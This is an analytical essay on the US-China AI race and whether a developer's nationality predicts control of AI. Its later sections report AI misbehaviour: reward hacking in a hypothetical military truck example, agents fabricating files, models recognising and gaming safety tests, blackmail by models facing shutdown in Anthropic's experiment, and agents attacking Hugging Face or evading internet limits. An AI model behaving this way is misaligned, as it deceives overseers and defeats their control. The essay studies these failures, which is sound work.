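Vance's examples of surveillance and censorship support the first step. The second is reasonable when the rival government can give the developer orders, which is what OpenAI feared about DeepSeek. The third does not follow, because the first two show that the rival is one source of danger, not that it is the only one that counts. Bessent took this third step in April 2026 when he called foreign standards the "real" threat to AI safety.

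The fourth step repeats the mistake in a more hopeful form. In another submission to the White House in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the American lead "ensures" that AI will benefit as many people as possible. An American lead might make that outcome more likely, but could ensure it only if American developers also kept control of what they build and whoever gives the orders wanted the benefits shared.

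Suppose a town hears that a hostile neighbour plans to build a dam upstream and could flood the town by opening the gates. The town hurries to build the dam first, so the neighbour can no longer flood it that way. But the town still doesn't know whether the dam will hold, and if it skimped on concrete to finish first, it may have made a flood more likely.

A defender could rescue the argument by weakening the third step to say that the rival is the largest danger rather than the only one. Bessent can be read this way when he calls China's getting ahead America's "biggest risk." The weaker claim may be true, but it requires some comparison of the dangers, and it supports only a weaker conclusion. American AI could then be a remedy for Chinese misuse and still need the same tests as before.

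The four steps are in logical rather than chronological order. Altman's op-ed was already close to the fourth in 2024. Some of the change in language came from a change of speakers, since scientists and company heads dominated the 2023 statement, while politicians did much of the talking later. Altman's wording is especially useful evidence because he appears in both periods, but nothing he wrote in 2024 shows that he had stopped worrying about control.

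### Political safety in China

Chinese regulators also make political loyalty part of AI safety, more explicitly. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, describes standards that the country's internet regulator issued in March 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" that include "undermining national unity". Developers must test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which they must update every month. They can't legally launch a model until they have filed it with the regulator and met the regulator's standards.

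One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The China Media Project tested the effect by asking three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes and also praised the government's work. The test covered only a few questions and three models, but the answers are what one would expect from the rules.

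An answer that helps a model pass China's test could count against it in the American one. China's rules determine which chatbots the public may use, while the American rules cover federal purchases and published evaluations. But a model's answers about Taiwan are poor evidence of whether its operators could shut it down.

Some of the 31 risks match international standards, and Chinese texts do sometimes address control. The Bletchley Declaration is the clearest case. The China Media Project reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks Chinese policy documents have begun to include existential risk under AI safety. His colleague Scott Singer sees a pledge by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024 as a sign of agreement on safeguards against catastrophe. The China Media Project is sceptical, partly because ten of those companies contributed to the standards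 on political content. Their contribution shows how they understand part of their duty, but it doesn't show that they are insincere about the rest, because a company can censor its chatbot and still be afraid of losing control of it.

The security minister, Chen Yixin, set out his priorities in an essay of 13 September 2026. According to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, he was most concerned about deepfakes and influence operations that could damage social stability, and then about cyberattacks. He did not mention human extinction.

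Confidence in the state may be one reason for this. Kuo suggests in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining the people responsible. A government with that much power over companies probably could order a shutdown faster than Washington. But somebody would have to notice the problem in time, and detaining the engineers wouldn't stop copies of the AI already running abroad. Like Americans who trust a developer because it is American, Chinese officials who trust one because it has to obey them are judging the AI by its developer.

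### Who gains from talk of a race

In a 2026 study, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell, Shakeel Hashim and a fourth author, who is a journalist, traced how American technology companies have promoted the idea of an AI race with China. The journalist set out much of their case in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. The article starts in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

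The companies gained in different ways. Palantir and Scale AI called for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Action Plan and used it to support every proposal.

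Companies have also used the race with China to justify opposite policies. Anthropic wants strict limits on selling advanced chips to China so that America stays ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies may believe what they say. But if the need to beat China can support either policy, a government can't use it to choose between them.

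People who profit from warning about China may still be right. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Motives can also be questioned on every side. In Paris, Vance asked whether big companies that want safety regulation are trying to protect their market position. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation that has spent money on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic. Someone's interest in a claim is a good reason to check carefully whether the claim is true.

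Transformer points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. This is evidence that the Chinese government is not racing to build such systems, but it is not conclusive, since the heads of several Chinese companies say that AGI is their goal.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also thinks the race story survives because it serves powerful interests, but he tests whether it holds up as an argument about national security. He teaches at Peking University and is affiliated with Yale, which makes his argument hard to classify by national allegiance. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that every month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that this view depends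 on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows developers down a lot, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer overall.

Abiri answers the first point with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. This is strong reason to doubt that a lead will be permanent, but a short lead can still be useful, as Mast's six days suggest. He answers the second by arguing that well-designed rules often help innovation, but much of the research he relies on is about environmental regulation and may not apply to AI.

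Loss of control bears on the third assumption. Abiri expects deregulation to make disinformation and cyberattacks worse in the near term and to spread the ability to make biological weapons after that. In the long term, he says, it "guarantees" that countries will deploy AGI they cannot control. That claim is too strong, because developers might solve the problem in time without being required to. But his argument doesn't depend on a guarantee. If oversight makes losing control even somewhat less likely, it contributes to national security, and a government has to weigh that contribution against the speed it would give up.

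## The argument that it matters most who builds advanced AI first

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI are also afraid of losing control of it. They see winning as a way to keep AI under control, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down to make its AI safe without falling behind, while a country in a close race can't. They don't believe that American AI is safe just because it is American.

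Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in June 2024 in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, claiming that "the free world's very survival" was at stake (quoted in Kannegieter, 2024). He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. According to a course page at Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he then founded an AI investment fund.

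Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Tegmark (2024) quotes the main passage in *The Hopium Wars*. Under Amodei's "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

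Both writers accept that AI may escape control. Aschenbrenner called reliable control of AI much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem", in a chapter summary reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, and he warned that failure could easily be catastrophic. He still thought the problem was probably solvable, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Amodei wrote about AI's dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay dated 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) put losing control first in his list of serious risks. Tegmark says both men agree with him that AI smarter than people could take over, and differ from him only in predicting that they will keep control of it.

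So neither writer makes the crude substitution of allegiance for control. They use allegiance to predict who is most likely to stay in control. Their argument has four premises:

1. The first country to build superintelligence may gain a decisive advantage over all the others.
2. If democracies don't build it, a rival will.
3. Democracies would use it better than a rival would, and would build it more carefully.
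4. A lead gives the leader time to spend on safety.

If all four are true, democracies should try to win, and winning will help them keep AI under control. But in *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that people who think racing is in a country's own interest underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner gains and neglect the alternatives.

### A decisive advantage

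Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that for him to be right, AI would have to improve in a sudden leap, because rivals could match gradual progress with projects of their own. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation.

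Nobody knows whether superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that it could locate an enemy's submarines and missile launchers, or make a missile shield that lets nothing through. The paper also reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and cites other analysts who think spies would soon wipe out any advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly put destructive capabilities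 in more hands. Still, the premise is only that the first builder *may* gain a decisive advantage, and governments prepare for many threats that are far from certain.

Katzke and Futerman grant the premise and argue that it makes racing more dangerous. An AI that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival. They also think the country would be more likely to lose control of such an AI. To be decisive, the AI would have to be far ahead of every other advanced AI as well as every army. It could probably get that far ahead only by improving extremely fast, perhaps by doing the research for its own successors. Methods that controlled one version might then fail on the next, and engineers would have little time to invent new ones.

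The point about severity is hard to dispute, but the point about likelihood is less certain, because more capable AI could also speed up research on control. AI companies plan to use it for that research, which would mean relying on AI they didn't yet know how to control.

The same premise gives the rival a reason to attack. A government that expected to end up at another country's mercy might bomb that country's data centres before the AI was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the leader could avoid an attack. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The leader might keep its project secret, but its buildings and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

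Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would go to war over this. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless computer research. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A rival might take a similar risk if it could see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself.

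### What China is trying to build

When Americans say that a rival will build superintelligence if they don't, they usually mean China. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to build it. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public statements or conduct that clearly looks like an attempt to build it first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy is consistent with this, since it mentions neither superintelligence nor AGI.

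Rendall and colleagues did not investigate China themselves, and some of what they cite is less reassuring. In October 2025, NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. China's public conduct is also limited evidence, since a government that did plan to race would have good reason not to announce it. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that such a project would be hard to hide, American intelligence agencies would probably notice a large one. The best reading of the evidence is that China wants very capable AI and has several companies pursuing AGI, but that its government is not yet running anything like a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. (In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended that America start a project of that kind to build AGI.)

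The premise could still be true in the long run. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even if everyone else held back, someone would probably build it eventually. But a rival who might build it in twenty years is a much weaker reason to hurry than one who might build it next year.

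China's AI progress also depends partly on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, and who loses some of that help if the leader slows down.

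Talk of a race could also cause one. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his essay makes the dangerous world he describes more likely, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it believes America is racing.

### Why both sides might race or hold back

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government that takes loss of control seriously might still race. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that its superintelligence will escape control and threaten human survival. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. The United States will then go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But if an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, it would do better to hold back.

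They describe the choice as a trust dilemma and give each outcome a score:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | Each gets 10 | United States gets 0, China gets 2 |
| United States races | United States gets 2, China gets 0 | Each gets 1 |

The United States does better to match what it expects China to do, because racing scores 1 rather than 0 if China races, and holding back scores 10 rather than 2 if China holds back. With these scores, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that China will do the same is greater than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

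The result depends on the score of 2 for racing alone, which is low because Katzke and Futerman expect racing to bring a serious danger of war, loss of control or dictatorship at home. Someone who expects the winner to keep control would score it much higher. If racing alone is worth more than 10, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The two sides are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not be enough to stop them from racing.

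Tegmark, at the other extreme, calls the contest a "suicide race" because he expects developers to build AGI before they can control it, so both sides lose if either builds it. He bases this partly on what his research group has seen since it began working on AI safety in 2017. But experts differ widely. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That makes a 90% chance of keeping control look optimistic, but it doesn't show that Tegmark is right.

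A government could reject a race to superintelligence and still want its country to lead in most uses of AI. Tegmark would go "full steam ahead" with controllable AI that does specific jobs, such as designing medicines, provided it meets national safety standards. Katzke and Futerman likewise distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general technological advantage.

People who favour a lead in AI reply that none of this helps if China goes ahead anyway. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Others think even Amodei concedes too much. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump that whoever wins AI wins.

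Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, takes a more useful approach. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think America should find out whether the premise is true before acting on it. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

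### Custodians and careful developers

A democracy might use superintelligence better than a dictatorship would and still be careless when building it. The third premise requires both better use and careful development, and the evidence for each is different.

Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance as long as America remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt it would remain one. An AI that gave one country power over all the others would give the few people in charge of it similar power over everyone else at home. These people could be company heads or part of the security establishment, and they might no longer need many human helpers to stage a coup. America's constitution is therefore a good reason to trust its government with advanced AI only if the constitution would remain in force after America built it first.

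People who expect democracies to develop AI more carefully argue that outsiders can step in when developers make mistakes. Journalists can expose a reckless company, legislators can question its managers, and engineers who resign can usually explain why. But Katzke and Futerman expect a race to make development fast, secret and free of public input. That would remove much of this advantage, so a secret American project might be no more careful than a secret Chinese one.

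American conduct so far doesn't settle the matter. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has announced that it aims for global AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident alarmed Amodei, who warned against treating it as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

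To make the claim about careful developers easier to check, Amodei also proposed that every company building the most advanced AI give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and Anthropic has promised to admit them whether or not its competitors do. Granting this access would be much better evidence of a company's care than the country where it is based, and a Chinese company that did so would deserve credit too.

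### How long a lead has to be

Winning helps with control only if the winner uses its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner thought a healthy lead would give America "room to maneuver", letting it "cash in" part of that lead to do extra work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues point out that a lot has to go right for this to work: China must not start a war first, America must then persuade or force China to accept a safety agreement without sacrificing too much, and the American government must want the agreement.

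The lead must also be long enough. *Situational Awareness* argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, unlike a lead of one or two months. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports him as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

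| Estimate | Time |
|---|---|
| Lead that leaves a reasonable margin for safety (Aschenbrenner) | 1 to 2 years |
| Extra time that could greatly reduce the risk (Amodei) | 1 to 2 years |
| Slowdown needed to make the risk very small (Lifland) | Many years |
| Largest usual American lead (Amodei, in Freedom Bunker) | 6 to 12 months |
| China's present lag (ChinaTalk) | 6 to 7 months |
| China's lag if it could not follow America (ChinaTalk) | 13 to 14 months |

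By most of these figures, America doesn't have the time it needs. Only the last one falls within Aschenbrenner's range, and it describes the lead America would have if nobody in China could learn from American models. The estimates of the time needed are also informed guesses, since nobody can say how long an unsolved problem will take to solve. Amodei and Lifland may disagree a little less than the table suggests, because reducing a risk greatly is easier than making it very small. But Lifland doesn't believe that developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

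Another problem is that America's lead over China is a national lead, but individual companies usually decide whether to slow down. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose America is a year ahead of China, and its best company is two months ahead of another American company. If the best company stops for six months to work on safety, it will fall behind its American competitor but stay ahead of China.

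Amodei therefore wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI. He acknowledges that some kinds of agreement are legally difficult and would need government support. Without such an agreement or a law, a country could have a large lead and nobody would be able to use that lead to slow down.

### Whether racing uses up the lead

A country that wants to stay ahead has to keep developing AI, which can use up the time it hoped to gain. Rendall and colleagues argue that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. A race therefore encourages developers to move people and money out of safety research and to withhold information that other researchers would need. Developers will also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide what happens to everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote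 a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

Katzke and Futerman's argument about war makes matters worse, because a long lead gives the rival more reason to attack the project or steal from it. With a short lead, the leader can't stop without risking being overtaken. A lead somewhere in between might be safe enough from attack and still useful, but a government would have to judge its length correctly while both sides were hiding their capabilities.

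Supporters of a lead can fairly reply that a country can also get ahead by slowing its rival. Amodei supports limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as well as better protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could lengthen the lead without making any American company hurry, but they might also convince China that it is in a race.

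Another reply, from ChinaTalk, is that slowing American companies may also slow the Chinese developers who learn from them. Suppose following American models saves Chinese developers six months. If American companies held back each new model for six more months of tests, Chinese developers would wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink America's lead more, but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computers loses less ground than one might expect.

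If ChinaTalk is right, America would give up less than it seems by using its lead to work on safety, which supports the fourth premise. But this also weakens the argument for racing, because America could then slow down by a useful amount and still be ahead.

Amodei doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. But the time it takes to make an AI controllable doesn't depend on how far behind China is. If the work takes three years and the lead is one year, his limit would end the slowdown two years too early. His promise that Anthropic would stop if safe AI proved impossible doesn't cover this case, in which safe AI is possible but takes longer than the lead.

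### Whether anyone has spent a lead on safety

Anthropic had pledged not to continue development without adequate safeguards, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This fits the fourth premise well, since the company tied its willingness to stop to having a lead. It is also a warning about the premise, because the race was close when the company dropped its promise to pause in a close race.

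Companies paused some of their work that summer anyway. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, an OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

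On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him saying that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also barred each new model from research on its successors' capabilities for 14 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

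These pauses disprove the most cynical prediction, that no company will ever stop while its competitors keep going. Anthropic's delay in November is the best example because the company gave up time to prevent trouble. OpenAI paused after trouble had already happened, as an airline grounds its planes after a crash, and a company would probably do that whether it was ahead or behind.

The pauses were also short. Six weeks is a small part of the year or two that Amodei thinks developers could use, though he called it "very substantial" in such a close race, and commercially it may be. Not every company paused, either. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. When one company waits and another continues, the first gets time to work on its own model, but the country's most advanced AI may keep improving as fast as before.

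So there is some evidence that a developer will give up weeks for safety, but these episodes don't show that one would give up a year. They also don't show that a lead over China made these delays possible. OpenAI and Anthropic could have stopped for a few weeks without such a lead, and Anthropic's policy in February was about its lead over a competitor.

### When the builder's identity is evidence about control

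It is reasonable to ask who is building an AI if the answer helps predict what the builder will do to keep control of it. If a country's law requires outside evaluators to inspect training and gives an agency the power to stop it, a developer there is more likely to keep control of its AI than one working where nobody checks. A lead over competitors is also a good sign if it is long enough to finish the remaining safety work and somebody has both the power and the intention to use it for that. Democracies may be more likely to meet these conditions, but one has to check whether they do.

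The builder's identity is poor evidence about control if the race is so close that even a careful developer can't stop without falling behind, or if nobody knows how to control the kind of AI in question. A careful surgeon is usually safer than a careless one, but the difference may not matter much in an operation that nobody knows how to perform.

Many travellers judge an airline by its home country, and that works fairly well where inspectors ground unsafe planes. If the inspectors began letting planes they had doubts about take off because a foreign airline might otherwise get there first, the airline's home country would no longer be a good reason to fly with it.

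## How AI built for one's own government can fail to serve it

Suppose a democratic country's defence ministry buys a planning system from a domestic company. The system decides where trucks, fuel and spare parts go so that the army can move at short notice. Its engineers are citizens who passed background checks, its servers are on a military base, and it ignores instructions from anyone outside the ministry. When asked about the constitution, it responds warmly. The system would do very well on a test of allegiance. But even if no spy or saboteur has tampered with it, it may not be intent-aligned, meaning it may not be trying to do what the ministry wants.

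### An order carried out to the letter

Suppose a defense ministry owns 1,000 trucks, of which 720 work. The minister wants to be able to send troops abroad quickly, so he orders an AI system to raise the share of working trucks from 72% to 90%. The system could have mechanics repair 180 trucks, which would take most of a year. It could instead list 200 of the broken trucks as awaiting disposal, which would leave 800 on the army's books, 90% of them working. This would meet the minister's target the same day, but the army could move no more troops than before.

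The system can do this without any grudge against the minister. During training, the developers had it draw up thousands of plans for imaginary armies and scored each plan by the percentage of trucks that worked at the end. The automatic procedure that adjusts the system's values strengthened whatever raised the score. At some point, a plan that relabelled a few trucks scored well with almost no effort, so relabelling became more likely in the next round. The score did not account for the trucks' purpose, which was to carry soldiers.

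A score only approximates the purpose behind it, and an AI system that searches hard enough for a high score will tend to find ways to get one without serving that purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. The classic case is a boat-racing agent that circled for points without finishing the race. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville finds the same problem throughout the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026, much as it appears at OpenAI and Anthropic. He quotes a paper by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, which calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

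The ministry could forbid changes to the list of trucks, though the system might then count a truck as working whenever its engine starts. Sending inspectors to drive a random sample of trucks would probably work better, because they would be hard to fool. But a more capable system is also better at finding loopholes, so a measure that was good enough for last year's model may not be for this year's.

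AI agents sometimes cover up failure in a similar way. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation, describes an experiment in which researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools and missing files. The agents ran on Chinese and American models, and those from both countries guessed at answers, substituted other sources or fabricated files instead of admitting failure. The researchers distinguished this from AI's ordinary tendency to make things up because the agents had information showing that they couldn't complete the task. A planning system that did this might invent a fuel report for a depot whose computer was down.

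### Good behaviour under test

Suppose the ministry notices the missing trucks, and the developers add audits to the training. The system now loses points whenever an auditor catches it relabelling a truck. Its score improves equally whether it stops relabelling altogether or only when an audit is likely. Tests may also look different from real work, with tidy names for the imaginary brigades, round numbers and no complaints from colonels. If the system picks up on these cues, it may learn to behave well during audits and keep relabelling trucks the rest of the time.

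An AI system can pass a ministry's tests and behave differently in use without planning to deceive anyone. This can happen if it learns one behavior for situations that resemble the tests and keeps another for everything else. A system with aims of its own would have a stronger reason to behave well during audits if it understood that auditors would retrain it after discovering those aims. The ministry would see the same clean test results in both cases.

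*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls such a system an "agentic insider threat" and compares it to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. The employee seems loyal, passes security audits and does valuable work, and the trouble appears only in circumstances nobody tested. The survey's conclusion that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent is true only because its definition requires the agent to pass every evaluation. In practice, a better test might catch it. The ministry could hide its audits among real assignments, or have researchers look for warning signs in the numbers inside the model. Background checks on the engineers would be less useful, since nobody involved is disloyal.

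Some evidence suggests that models can tell when someone is testing them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu an Anthropic test that places them in fictional scenarios where something threatens their goals or continued operation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising the test to nearly matching American ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80%.

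Good results are less reassuring when a model probably knew it was being tested, although a model can recognise a test without cheating on it and might behave just as well in real work. Neo Research attributed the change to a general rise in capability, which suggests that the problem will grow in any country as its AI improves.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That is a good reason to go beyond ordinary evaluations when testing both Chinese and American models.

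### Side effects of political training

Suppose an election is coming, and the government wants the planning system to stop embarrassing the army. The developers have it write hundreds of press statements, rewarding the ones that sound confident and marking down the ones that dwell on shortages. They mean to change only what the system tells the press. But many of the same adjustable values produce both the statements and the plans, so this training can make the plans more optimistic too. The system may start to understate fuel shortages when it briefs the generals, which would make it less useful in a war even though it sounds more patriotic.

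An experiment on DeepSeek-R1 may have found a real example. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer, which should not have affected the quality of the program. CrowdStrike used 121 descriptions and sent each combination five times, making 30,250 requests. Another AI model graded the programs for security. When CrowdStrike compared its grades with a person's on 85 of the answers, the grader was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

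In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable when the request mentioned no particular customer, compared with 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure programs. The model refused 45% of requests to write programs for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in detail. CrowdStrike ran the published model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

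CrowdStrike describes the change for Tibet as an increase of almost 50%. That is roughly right as a proportion, but in 250 programs it means about 20 more bad ones than usual. With 121 descriptions, one or two could stand out that much by luck, though luck is a less likely explanation for a pattern across several topics that the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike also sells security products, and it gives details for only two Western models, which it doesn't name. Its result would be much more convincing if somebody with nothing to sell repeated the test on newer models and included words that are politically sensitive in other countries. That needn't be difficult, because anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and CrowdStrike published its list of descriptions.

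CrowdStrike doesn't know what caused the difference, but it thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write insecure programs. It guesses that the cause was "emergent misalignment", in which training for one narrow trait unexpectedly makes a model behave badly elsewhere. Training the model to satisfy China's rules on political content may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and those associations could then have affected the code it wrote. A more mundane possibility is that the model had seen few ordinary programming jobs for such customers and performed worse because the request was unusual.

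If CrowdStrike's guess is right, political training made the model worse at a job its developers wanted it to do well. The same thing could happen to an American developer who trains a model to be free of ideological bias for a federal contract, because that is also training for a political trait. The developer would have to check what else the training had changed.

It is also unclear whether such traits survive distillation, in which a company trains a new model on the outputs of a Chinese one. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made this way from Meta's Llama, and it often showed even stronger biases than the original DeepSeek model. But Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that censorship did not survive in a model that CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs,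 CTGT's model said there was evidence that they existed, whereas a DeepSeek model had claimed there was none. These tests used different models and measured different things, so both results may be correct.

### American and Chinese models in the same tests

The fairest way to find out whether such failures follow national lines is to give models from both countries the same test. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports the best-known attempt, from 2025. Tegmark told the Senate panel about this kind of experiment, in which a model facing shutdown learns of an executive's affair. The models worked as email agents with access to sensitive company data, The Decoder explains, and could send messages without anyone checking them. Anthropic counted how often each model resorted to blackmail:

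| Model | Developer's country | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | United States | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 79% |

The Chinese model had the lowest rate, but a difference of one percentage point is too small to be meaningful. Anthropic's own model did worst, so it would be hard to accuse the company of designing the test to favor its own model. Anthropic built the scenario so that a model could pursue its goal only by doing harm. The rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but this matters less for comparing models, since they all faced the same scenario. The larger limitation is that one Chinese model can't represent the country's whole industry.

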